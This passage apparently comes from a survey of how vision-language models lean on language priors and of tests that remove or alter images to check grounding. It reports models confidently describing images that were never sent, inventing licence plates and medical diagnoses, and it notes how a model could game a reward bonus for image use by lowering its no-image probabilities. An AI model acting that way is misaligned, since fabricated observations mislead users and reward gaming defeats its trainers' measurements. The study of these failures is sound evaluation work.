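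The Post-hoc method, which penalizes the answers a model gives to an empty image, has the lowest PAR. But it also raised the number of questions answered correctly without the image from 147 to 385, and that increase can't come from better use of visual evidence. The training may have taught the model to prefer unusual answers. Ma and colleagues believe it pushed the model toward random guessing. Random guesses would get about 1,125 of the 4,500 questions right, so a total of 385 could reflect a partial shift toward either unusual answers or random guessing.

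Such answers do not directly account for the gain in accuracy, because the accuracy figure excludes all 385 questions. On the rest, the trained model got about 2,550 right, compared with about 2,230 for the original model on its own slightly larger set. But the exclusion removes only questions where the right answer became the model's first choice without the image. On others, the probability of the right answer without the image might have risen from, say, 2% to 20%, so that a faint visual cue was then enough. The model would then be answering better because its prior was weaker, even though it read images no better. Its heavy losses on everyday photographs are also evidence against better use of images in general.

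PAR can also mislead when training changes the answers a model gives without the image. It compares each trained model's answers with the image to that model's own new answers without it, so scrambling the answers without the image would lower PAR even if every answer with the image stayed the same. A fairer comparison would use the original model's answers without the image as the baseline for every version, on the same 4,353 questions.

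MAPS, Ma and colleagues' own method, adds knowledge instead of penalizing answers:

1. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 writes a question with ten options about each of many common expectations.
2. The researchers keep the expectations for which the model they are training gives one option a probability above 90%.
3. For each of these, Claude writes 20 sentences describing real exceptions.
4. The researchers train the model on those sentences.

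The training uses no images, so it is unlikely to have improved the model's visual perception. More likely, it weakened the model's prior, so the visual evidence the model already had influenced its answers more. By Bayes' rule, this is an improvement if the original prior was too strong. MAPS left the RealWorldQA score almost unchanged at 71.68, and it lowered PAR by 3.4 to 8.1 points in six other models.

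The gain may still be partly specific to the benchmark. Claude also listed the expectations behind ViSiP-Bench. Ma and colleagues kept the training sentences separate from the test items, but both can concern the same expectation. For example, a sentence about heart-shaped watermelons could prepare a model for a picture of a square one. Lowering the threshold in step 2 from 90% to 50% reduced PAR further, to 33.09%, but raised the number of questions answered correctly without the image from 154 to 218. The best control would test MAPS on expectations withheld from its training and on ordinary scenes where the usual answer is right.

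Reinforcement learning could reward use of the image more directly. In this kind of training, a model produces answers, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A rule that rewards only correct answers has the same weakness as ordinary training, since it pays equally for a correct guess. A designer could add a bonus for how much the image helps:

bonus = ln P(answer | Q, V) − ln P(answer | Q)

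If the right answer has a probability of 0.9 with the image and 0.3 without it, the bonus is ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10. The model could raise the bonus to 4.50 by lowering the probability without the image to 0.01, even if it answered no better with the image. To prevent this, the designer could take the probability without the image from a frozen copy of the original model. The gain should then appear as higher accuracy with the image, on both ordinary and unusual images.

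### Examples in the prompt

A model may also do better when its prompt includes a few solved examples. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used up to 32 example pictures with questions and answers. The tasks covered counting legs, naming colors and shapes, and judging direction and position. The main test had 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones, such as a peacock with three legs.

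| Model | Change on altered pictures, 16 examples | Change on ordinary pictures, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |

If the examples had only taught the models how to format their answers, the models should have improved on both kinds of picture. The researchers balanced the answers in the examples where possible, so copying the most frequent answer wouldn't help.

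About half of the examples were altered pictures, however, so a model could learn from them that unusual answers are common in this test. A model that favored unusual answers would do worse on ordinary pictures, but the two large models didn't overall, so they must have used the image to tell the two kinds apart. Counting is a partial exception, because the 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on altered animals but lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. Part of its gain may reflect a general shift toward unusual counts. Two further controls would help: using only ordinary pictures as examples, and keeping the examples but replacing the final picture with a blank one.

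Wang and colleagues also tested where the prior comes from by blocking parts of the picture as the model answered. They used an interpretability tool to find and block the visual tokens that the model represents as "peacock". With no examples in the prompt, blocking these tokens raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B by 14.2 points on counting and 15.0 on color. Blocking the same number of random tokens worked less well on all five tasks. This fits CounterCount's finding that recognizing an animal in the picture can trigger the prior even when the question doesn't name the animal.

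Examples did not make up for weak vision. When the researchers asked models to count 8 to 16 simple shapes, a task with no usual answer to fall back on, examples raised accuracy on some counts and lowered it on others. Smaller models also gained less from examples on altered pictures, and at 8 billion parameters, accuracy on unusual directions fell.

### Editing the model's internal vectors

Researchers can also try to remove a prior from the vectors inside a model. In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions that best describe a prior's effect are also the best ones to edit. They gave four models a screenshot and asked which of four regions contained a certain button or menu item. They also wrote in the prompt that an earlier screen had shown the target in a different region. When this sentence made a model abandon a correct answer, the model switched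 to the outdated region 69% to 99% of the time.

For each example, the researchers ran the model once with the outdated sentence and once with an irrelevant one. They subtracted the second internal vector from the first and looked for directions that the differences shared. Out of 4,096 dimensions, 32 directions captured 50% to 64% of the change in new examples, measured by squared length. When they shuffled the pairs so that each difference mixed two unrelated examples, the resulting directions captured 38% to 51%.

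The better description hardly improved the repair. The researchers took 66 cases in which the outdated sentence had caused the error and removed a quarter of the change along 16 of the directions:

edited vector = z − 0.25 × P(z − z_ref)

Here z is the vector with the outdated sentence, z_ref is the vector with the irrelevant sentence, and P keeps only the part of a vector along the chosen directions.

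| Edit | Correct answers restored, of 66 |
|---|---|
| Directions from matched pairs | 60 |
| Directions from shuffled pairs | 59 |
| Shuffled edit, only the part along the matched directions | 59 |
| Shuffled edit, only the part at right angles to them | 20 |
| Random direction, same size | 7 |

The two sets of directions differed overall but produced similar edits in these cases, which is why they worked about equally well. A direction that describes a prior accurately therefore doesn't necessarily change behavior better than a rougher one. The random edits show that the size of the change alone was not enough.

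This method is more useful for studying models than for fixing them. The prior came from a sentence in the prompt, not from training, and the edit requires z_ref, which comes from running the same question without that misleading sentence. That run already gives the right answer in all 66 cases, because the researchers selected only cases where it did. A stronger test would learn the directions in advance and apply them without z_ref, including to prompts in which the sentence about the earlier screen is still true. It would also move the target to another region of the screenshot and check whether the edited model's answer moves with it.

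## Testing grounding by taking the image away

A simple way to check whether a benchmark measures vision is to run it without the images. Researchers have done this since the question-only baselines of 2015, and in 2026 they found that leading commercial models still kept much of their accuracy. These results are easy to misread, because a right answer without the image suggests that the question can be answered without it, but is much weaker evidence of what the model does when it has the image.

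### What a blind score can and cannot show

If models reliably beat chance on a question without its image, the question doesn't need the image, but the models may still use the image when they have it. A model that answers "yellow" for a banana it can't see may still answer "green" when it sees a green one. On a benchmark where every banana is yellow, that model would get the same scores as one that ignores images.

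Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, demonstrated that a text model had learned to use an input it could often have managed without. The task was to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70%, compared with 91% for a model that saw both. The researchers then took examples that simple models had answered correctly and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. The model that saw both sentences got 76% to 90% of the rewritten examples right for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% for the sixth.

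A low blind score doesn't mean a benchmark is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some shortcuts appear only in the full input. The rule in VQA v2 that links "what sport" and a racket to "tennis" is one such shortcut, since a model can't detect the racket without the image.

One kind of blind test trains a separate model on the text alone, which measures how much the dataset's wording reveals about the answers. The other withholds the image from a vision-language model that has already been trained. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) warns that results of the second kind are ambiguous, because a model trained on complete inputs may behave strangely when part of the input is missing.

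### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, a 2026 Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues sent leading models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The question set, Phantom-0, covers 20 categories, including chest X-rays, license plates and satellite views. GPT-5 judged the replies, and any reply that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. Models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories.

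The details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate as BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The rate depends heavily on the prompt. Adding a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised it to between 90% and 100% for most models. The companies' consumer apps detected missing images more often than their APIs did, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

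In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely stated an image was attached. Diseases together outnumbered normal findings, and the common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. Because the prompt claimed there was an image, the result is most relevant to software that reports an attachment it has lost, and less so to a user who forgets to add one.

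Strict rules about the form of the answer can also make a model more likely to answer without the image. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often its models attempted an answer when the images were removed from CharXiv, a test about charts. Under strict rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 88.8% of the time and GPT-5.1 Thinking 34.3%. Under looser rules, the rates were 54% and 34.1%. The strict rules explain much of the newer model's rate, but it still did worse than its predecessor under the looser ones.

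### How much benchmark accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. They divided accuracy without images by accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. This score averaged 70% to 80% for the models and ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

Most of the prompts told the models that they had to select an answer, so a correct letter in response may be only a guess, even though the name suggests that the models imagined an image each time.

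The raw ratio also gives credit for chance. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 75% with images and flips a coin without them has a mirage score of 67%, although it has kept none of its ability. A fairer measure subtracts chance from both scores:

share kept = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

The table applies this formula to three of the benchmarks, using the study's counts of correct answers. MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge, have five options per question. The version of MMMU-Pro the researchers used has four.

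| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share kept, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
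| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The correction lowers every figure by 11 to 22 points, but the corrected figures are still high for tests of vision. Part of what remains probably comes from legitimate knowledge, because many medical questions describe the patient. Part may come from familiarity with the benchmarks. Naming the dataset in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and the prompts in the main experiments named both datasets.

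The counts also contradict one of the study's main claims, that every model's score without images was higher than its gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without the images and gained 36.7 points with them. Its gain was also larger than its score without images on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from a different run, but even then the claim would not be robust.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

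ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions in its original training.

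If a model can beat radiologists on ReXVQA without seeing the X-rays, a high score on the benchmark can't establish that another model reads X-rays well.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the multimodal models, because the text-only model had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind. The radiologists had not been able to learn which answers are most often correct on the benchmark, and the models in 2015 beat people at blind guessing for the same reason. A more informative comparison would train two copies of one multimodal model on those questions, one with the X-rays and one without, and measure the difference in their scores.

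### Why telling the model lowered its score

A common way to find questions that don't need their images is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without saying so. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when told the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, saying nothing gave better results in 23 subjects, worse in five and equal in two.

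The researchers suggest that the model works in two ways. When it is explicitly guessing, it reasons cautiously from the text. When it behaves as if an image were present, it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark.

That is possible, but the added instruction told the model that the image was missing and also asked it to use its knowledge and write down a reason, which could change the answers by itself. The comparison also covers only one model. Researchers could separate these effects by stating that the image is missing without asking for a guess or a reason, and by trying several wordings of each prompt.

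Whatever the cause, blind accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the model and the benchmark. A designer who removes only the questions that models answer correctly when told to guess will miss some that models can answer with a different prompt. Blind scores should therefore be reported with the exact prompt, and benchmark designers should try several prompts and report the highest score. ViSiP-Bench uses a prompt that tells models to guess, so its counts of questions answered correctly without an image may be too low.

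### B-Clean and the questions it removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models on existing benchmarks:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Run the models with images on the questions that remain.

An optional extra step, which they didn't use here, also removes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer. The table shows the results for the same three models.

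| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Questions after | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| Share removed | 77.0% | 74.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The three-quarters figure overstates how many questions don't need their images, because luck accounts for a large part of it. If three models guess independently among five options, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With four options, it is 58%. B-Clean would therefore remove about half the questions from a benchmark even if every question required its image.

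The three models also overlapped surprisingly little in which MicroVQA questions they answered correctly without the image. If each model's right answers had been independent of the others', B-Clean would have removed 79% of the questions, and it removed 77%. If questions gave away their answers, several models should have answered the same ones correctly. The overlap was greater on the other two benchmarks, where B-Clean would have removed 82% and 85% if the right answers had been independent. Models that know different things could also overlap very little, so this doesn't prove that the right answers were lucky. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would help distinguish luck from knowledge.

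GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. With only 240 questions, a random guesser would do that badly about one time in 20, but a better explanation is that the filter keeps only questions GPT-5.1 answered wrong without the image. When the model can't interpret an image and repeats its earlier answer, it is always wrong, whereas a random guess would be right a fifth of the time.

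Suppose a model can read half of the images in a five-option test and otherwise gives its usual text-based guess, which is right 20% of the time. It scores 60% on the full test. Cleaning removes every question the model would guess correctly from the text, so its score falls to 50%, even though the benchmark had no flaws and the model is no worse at reading images. In this simple case, the lower score is the better estimate of the model's vision.

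The remaining questions are probably not typical. Questions that require obscure knowledge are more likely to remain. So are questions with a wrong answer key, since models will rarely choose the answer marked correct. If 5% of MicroVQA's questions had a wrong key and nearly all of them remained, they would make up about a fifth of the cleaned set. The fall from 61.5% to 15.4% therefore reflects the loss of shortcuts and lucky guesses as well as a larger share of harder or faulty questions, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

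The changes in ranking are modest as well. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on every benchmark, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. After cleaning, about ten questions separated the two on MedXpertQA-MM and about five on MMMU-Pro. But GPT-5.1 lost an eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro, which is harder to attribute to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score there didn't change, which is odd because it means that, with images, the model did no better on the removed questions than on the rest, even though the removed questions included all 858 it had answered correctly without images.

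Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaned set depends on which models take part, that some questions answerable without the image may remain, and that the scores are neither absolute measures nor comparable with those of models outside the group. They also say they aren't claiming that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid. B-Clean would be fairer if it chose each model's questions using only the other models' blind answers, so that a model's own lucky guesses couldn't affect which questions it faced.

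### Pruning a benchmark with a control

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, offer a more careful way to find exploitable questions. They divide a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only Qwen2-7B on the questions and answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so every question is scored with a model that never trained on it. The difference from Qwen2-7B's score before this training shows how much patterns in the benchmark help a model answer without the images.

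| Benchmark | Untrained, without images | Trained on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |

An ordinary blind test would have missed the problem with VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about videos of indoor spaces. The untrained model scored 25.5 on its multiple-choice questions, about the same as on MMStar, whose designers had filtered out questions that text-only models could answer. Training added 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar. The answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench is "2", an even stronger skew than in VQA v1 ten years earlier.

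On MMMU, the benchmark MMMU-Pro is based on, training on other questions hardly helped, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Models seem to answer these from general knowledge, and benchmark designers can't prevent that by balancing the answers. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models answered correctly, but the three models in the B-Clean experiment still scored 45% to 50% on it without images.

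Brown, Yang and colleagues then used handwritten rules, based only on answer statistics, to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. They tested the result on LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model that they had trained on similar questions. Its score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the improvement came from the choice of questions.

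B-Clean has no such control. The rules here also don't depend on which questions the tested model guessed correctly. The benefit varied, though, and the gap barely changed for models whose blind scores were already low. The pruned benchmark also has a different mix of questions, and the researchers released it as a separate test, not a replacement.

### Two proposed kinds of mirage

A model that invents an image when none is present might also answer without using an image it does have. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They classified a model's response to an image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as non-mirage-like if it then said it was unsure or couldn't answer. They set aside the cases in between.

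To reduce the influence of the subject matter, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage-like response and another did not. They then trained simple probes on the models' internal vectors to distinguish the two kinds of response. The table compares the probes' accuracy with that of a classifier given only the text of the responses. Random guessing would score 50%.

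| Benchmark | Ovis, probe | Ovis, words only | Qwen, probe | Qwen, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes therefore detected more than word choice, though only slightly more on some benchmarks. The Ovis result on MedXpertQA comes from only 18 training and validation examples.

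Another type of probe used the difference between the vectors with and without the image, and reached 97.4% on VQA-RAD. This result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers defined the labels by comparing the model's responses with and without the image, and some of the vectors came from the text of those same responses. If one response describes a lung and the other declines to answer, their vectors will differ.

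The labels are also uncertain. A model that reads an X-ray correctly may give the same answer it would have guessed without the image, and this method would still label the response mirage-like. Only testing the model with a different image could show whether its answer depended on the picture.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In a textual-bias mirage, the model answers from the wording and ignores visual information. In a spurious-image mirage, it forms internal representations of visual content that isn't there and answers from those. Removing textual clues from benchmarks or training data might prevent textual-bias mirages but would not prevent spurious-image ones.

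Their evidence is a difference between benchmarks. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that led to mirages, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much a question's text helps Ovis to find the right answer a\*:

Prior Harnessing Index = log P(a\* | question) − log P(a\* | "What is the answer?")

The average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If the logarithms are natural, the average MMMU-Pro question made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable, while the average VQA-RAD question made it about a third less probable. Ovis still produced mirages on VQA-RAD, and the researchers infer that it was relying on imagined images.

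The index doesn't establish this, because it is based only on the right answer. A question can strongly suggest a wrong answer and still have a low index, in which case the mirage would come from the text. The researchers also trained probes separately on questions that did and didn't seem to need an image. This should have improved the separation if each group contained mainly one kind of mirage, but it didn't. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis and say that confirming it would require interventions on the model, such as activation patching.

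### Missing and irrelevant images in later tests

Later tests use a blank or unrelated image instead of removing the image entirely. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used related, unrelated, and blank or noisy images from ten subject areas, and reported mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also distinguishes wrong images from the same field from those from a different field, and checks its automated judges against human labels. The failures that remained after training were concentrated in cases where valid and wrong images were hard to tell apart.

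In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested three vision-language models, which rarely declined to answer under standard prompts. Across their experiments, which also covered groups of cooperating models, systems did decline when evidence was absent, but tried to interpret evidence that was degraded or contradictory. A test with no image may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles a blurred one. Answers about blurred images are also harder to score, because the images may still contain enough information to justify an answer. For this reason, *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), which tests medical models on progressively degraded images, cautions that its mirage label doesn't prove an answer was independent of the image.

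Models often underestimate how much a missing input would change their answers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model had to name a film's genres from either its poster or its plot summary and predict what it would answer with both. In the median case, restoring the missing input changed 70.1% of the answers, while the models had predicted a change for less than 10%. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it included a remark that repeating the answer was fine if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that remark for two of the models raised their median predicted rate of change from 10.3% to 32.0%, but they still usually underestimated the effect.

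## Testing grounding by changing the image

Removing the image can show that a question can be answered without it, but it doesn't show whether a model uses the image when it has one. To test that, researchers keep the question the same and change the image. As with the banana on the tablecloth, the answer should change when the relevant object changes and stay the same when only the background changes.

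A test needs both changes, because a model could also respond to the tablecloth, to traces of photo editing or to noise. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) includes such controls in a counting experiment that replaces a model's stored vectors for one image with those for another. In one control, the new image differs only in the color of an object in a decoy quadrant, so the count stays the same. In another, the new vectors come from the same image. The output was identical in all 59 of these runs, so the replacement procedure itself didn't alter the answers.

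### What pair accuracy can and cannot separate

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of images and a yes/no question for each pair. The correct answer is "yes" for one image and "no" for the other. A model that answers from the question alone gives the same answer for both images. It gets 50% of the 200 answers right, but its pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both answers right, is 0%.

Suppose two models use the images on 40 of 100 pairs and get all of those right. On the other 60 pairs, one model repeats its prior and gets one image right in each. The other picks one of the two answers at random for every image, so it also gets half of them right on average. Both models average 140 correct answers out of 200, or 70%. But the guessing model gets both images right on an average of a quarter of the 60 pairs, so its pair accuracy is 55%, compared with 40% for the model that repeats its prior.

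| How the model answers | Items right | Both right | Both wrong | Answer changes | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the prior | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Always flips a coin | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Looks on 40% of pairs, otherwise repeats the prior | 70% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Looks on 40% of pairs, otherwise flips a coin | 70% | 55% | 15% | 70% | 79% |

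The last column separates the two models. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls it directional accuracy. For yes/no pairs, it is the number of pairs with both answers right divided by the number on which the answer changes, here 40/40 and 55/70. It has to be reported with the rate of change, since a model that changed its answer on only one pair, correctly, would also score 100%. An irrelevant change to the image would also separate the models, because the one that repeats its prior would keep its answers, while the coin-flipping one would change about 30% of them.

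Pair accuracy is hard to correct for chance. The usual method subtracts the 25% expected from coin flips and rescales, which gives (55 − 25)/75, or 40%, for the coin-flipping model but only 20% for the model that repeats its answer. The 20% is too low because a model that gives the same answer for both images never gets a pair right by luck. Subtracting the percentage of pairs with both answers wrong from the percentage with both right gives 40% for each model, which is how often each one used the image.

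### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the paired design of VQA v2 to vision-language models and adds a second question. Each group has two images and two questions, and every question has a different answer for each image. The researchers built it in three steps:

1. They searched for pairs of captioned photographs that two image-matching models, CLIP and BLIP-2, confused with each other.
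2. ChatGPT read both captions and wrote questions whose answers should differ between the photographs.
3. Two people checked each item, and the researchers kept it only if both agreed on the answer.

The English test has 7,600 items. As a check, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the text of half the benchmark and tested it on the other half. The model did no better than chance, although the same procedure easily beat chance on six older benchmarks.

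The table gives scores for people and selected models. Group accuracy requires all four answers in a group to be right. The last column follows from the first two, because getting exactly one image right in a two-answer pair means giving the same answer for both images.

| | Items right | Pair accuracy | Group accuracy | Same answer for both images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 5.8% |
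| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9% | 61.3% | 36.9% | 37.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 58.6% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 50.0% |

The newest models in the table date from 2025, so current ones may score closer to people. More recent results cover smaller open models. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports group accuracies of 35.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 35.5% for InternVL3-8B.

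All five models in the table got both images wrong on less than 2% of pairs, so they behave much more like the model that repeats its prior than the one that guesses at random. Luck therefore adds little to their pair accuracy. But a repeated answer doesn't prove that a language prior was responsible. The researchers chose images that CLIP confuses, and a model whose encoder can't distinguish two photographs will also give the same answer twice.

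Another result suggests that the models can often tell the two images apart. When *NaturalBench* forces a model to give different answers, by assigning each answer to the image that makes it more probable, GPT-4o's pair accuracy rises from 65.0% to 94.0% and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 38.6% to 86.2%. Guessing would score 50% under this rule. The image usually shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but not always far enough to change the answer. The rule can't help a user who has only one photograph, because it requires two images to compare.

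NaturalBench scores also depend on the prompt format. When Abhinandan and colleagues moved the question from after the image to before it, without changing the content, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's group accuracy fell from 27.7% to 10.2%. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to everything and fell from 12.3% to zero.

### Real swaps and edited images

Using matched pairs of real images avoids the risk that a model responds to signs of editing. Zhang and colleagues' pathology benchmark pairs tissue slides from two patients with the same type of cancer. Both slides come from the same source site, so they share staining and scanning methods, but only one patient's report records a given finding, such as dead tissue.

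In a simpler first test, they asked 17 models whether cancer had spread to a lymph node, showing each model a blank image, the whole slide, or just the area experts had marked. Most models gave identical answers in all three conditions.

They then trained their own model on real pairs and measured its sensitivity, the sum of the differences in answer probabilities between the two slides. One version, trained on a mixture of ordinary questions and pairs, had a sensitivity of 0.108 and a directional accuracy of 65.5%. A second version, trained only on pairs, had a sensitivity of 0.190 and a directional accuracy of 64.8%. This second version reacted much more strongly to a change of slide but was no more likely to react correctly. Even a perfect reader would get some of these pairs wrong, because a report describes the whole specimen and a slide shows only one section.

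In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 pairs of images from Vo and colleagues, each with an ordinary picture of an animal or object and an edited version. The model answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same answer after the edit. Its correct answers on the ordinary images show that it understood the question, but not that it counted anything.

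Running an image through an editing program can also change a model's answer, even when the program is told to change nothing. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), researchers used a program to remove one object from each of 500 images, and as a control told the same program to leave the images unchanged. Removing the object changed 9.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, compared with 3.6% for the control. When the model reasoned before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. The removals had a real effect, but without the control it would have looked larger than it was, and more than twice as large when the model reasoned first.

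Sun and colleagues also showed models the ordinary and altered images together. This often helped with counts and layouts, but the setup tests how well models compare two pictures, and someone using an assistant usually has only one.

### Blurring an image step by step

Researchers can also gradually remove detail from an image instead of changing what it shows. Zhou and colleagues blurred the images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until object outlines were unrecognizable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. Random guesses on a yes/no question would match the original answer at any one step half the time, but at all seven steps less than 1% of the time.

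Averaged over the benchmarks, 28.7% to 48.1% of the three models' answers stayed the same through all seven steps. On RePOPE, a corrected version of the POPE object test, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the unchanged answers, about half of the total, were 93.3% correct. The researchers conclude that models get credit on benchmarks for answers that don't change when the image loses detail.

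A model that had used every image could produce the same numbers. Suppose a model gets 93% of yes/no questions right, says "no" to half of them, and defaults to "no" whenever it can't make out the image. Under heavy blur, its "no" answers all stay the same and its "yes" answers all change to "no". The unchanged half is still about 93% correct because the model gave those answers when the image was clear. The seven-match rule excludes random guessing but not a fixed fallback answer. Blurring both images of a pair would be more informative, since at least one of the two answers would then have to change or be wrong.

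### "Seeing without Looking"

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) first tested models on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture. They deleted a random share of the image tokens just before these entered the language model. With 75% of the tokens removed, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% in accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B showed no steady decline as more tokens were removed, and did slightly better with 25% removed than with none. The test had 300 questions, so a loss of three points is about nine answers.

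The researchers offer three explanations. The tokens may be redundant, the questions may need only a rough impression of the scene, or the models may be answering from language priors. To tell these apart, they also altered the pictures. On POPE, blacking out three quarters of each picture lowered the seven models they tested from 94–98% to 76–81%, and replacing the whole picture with a black one lowered them to 50–57%.

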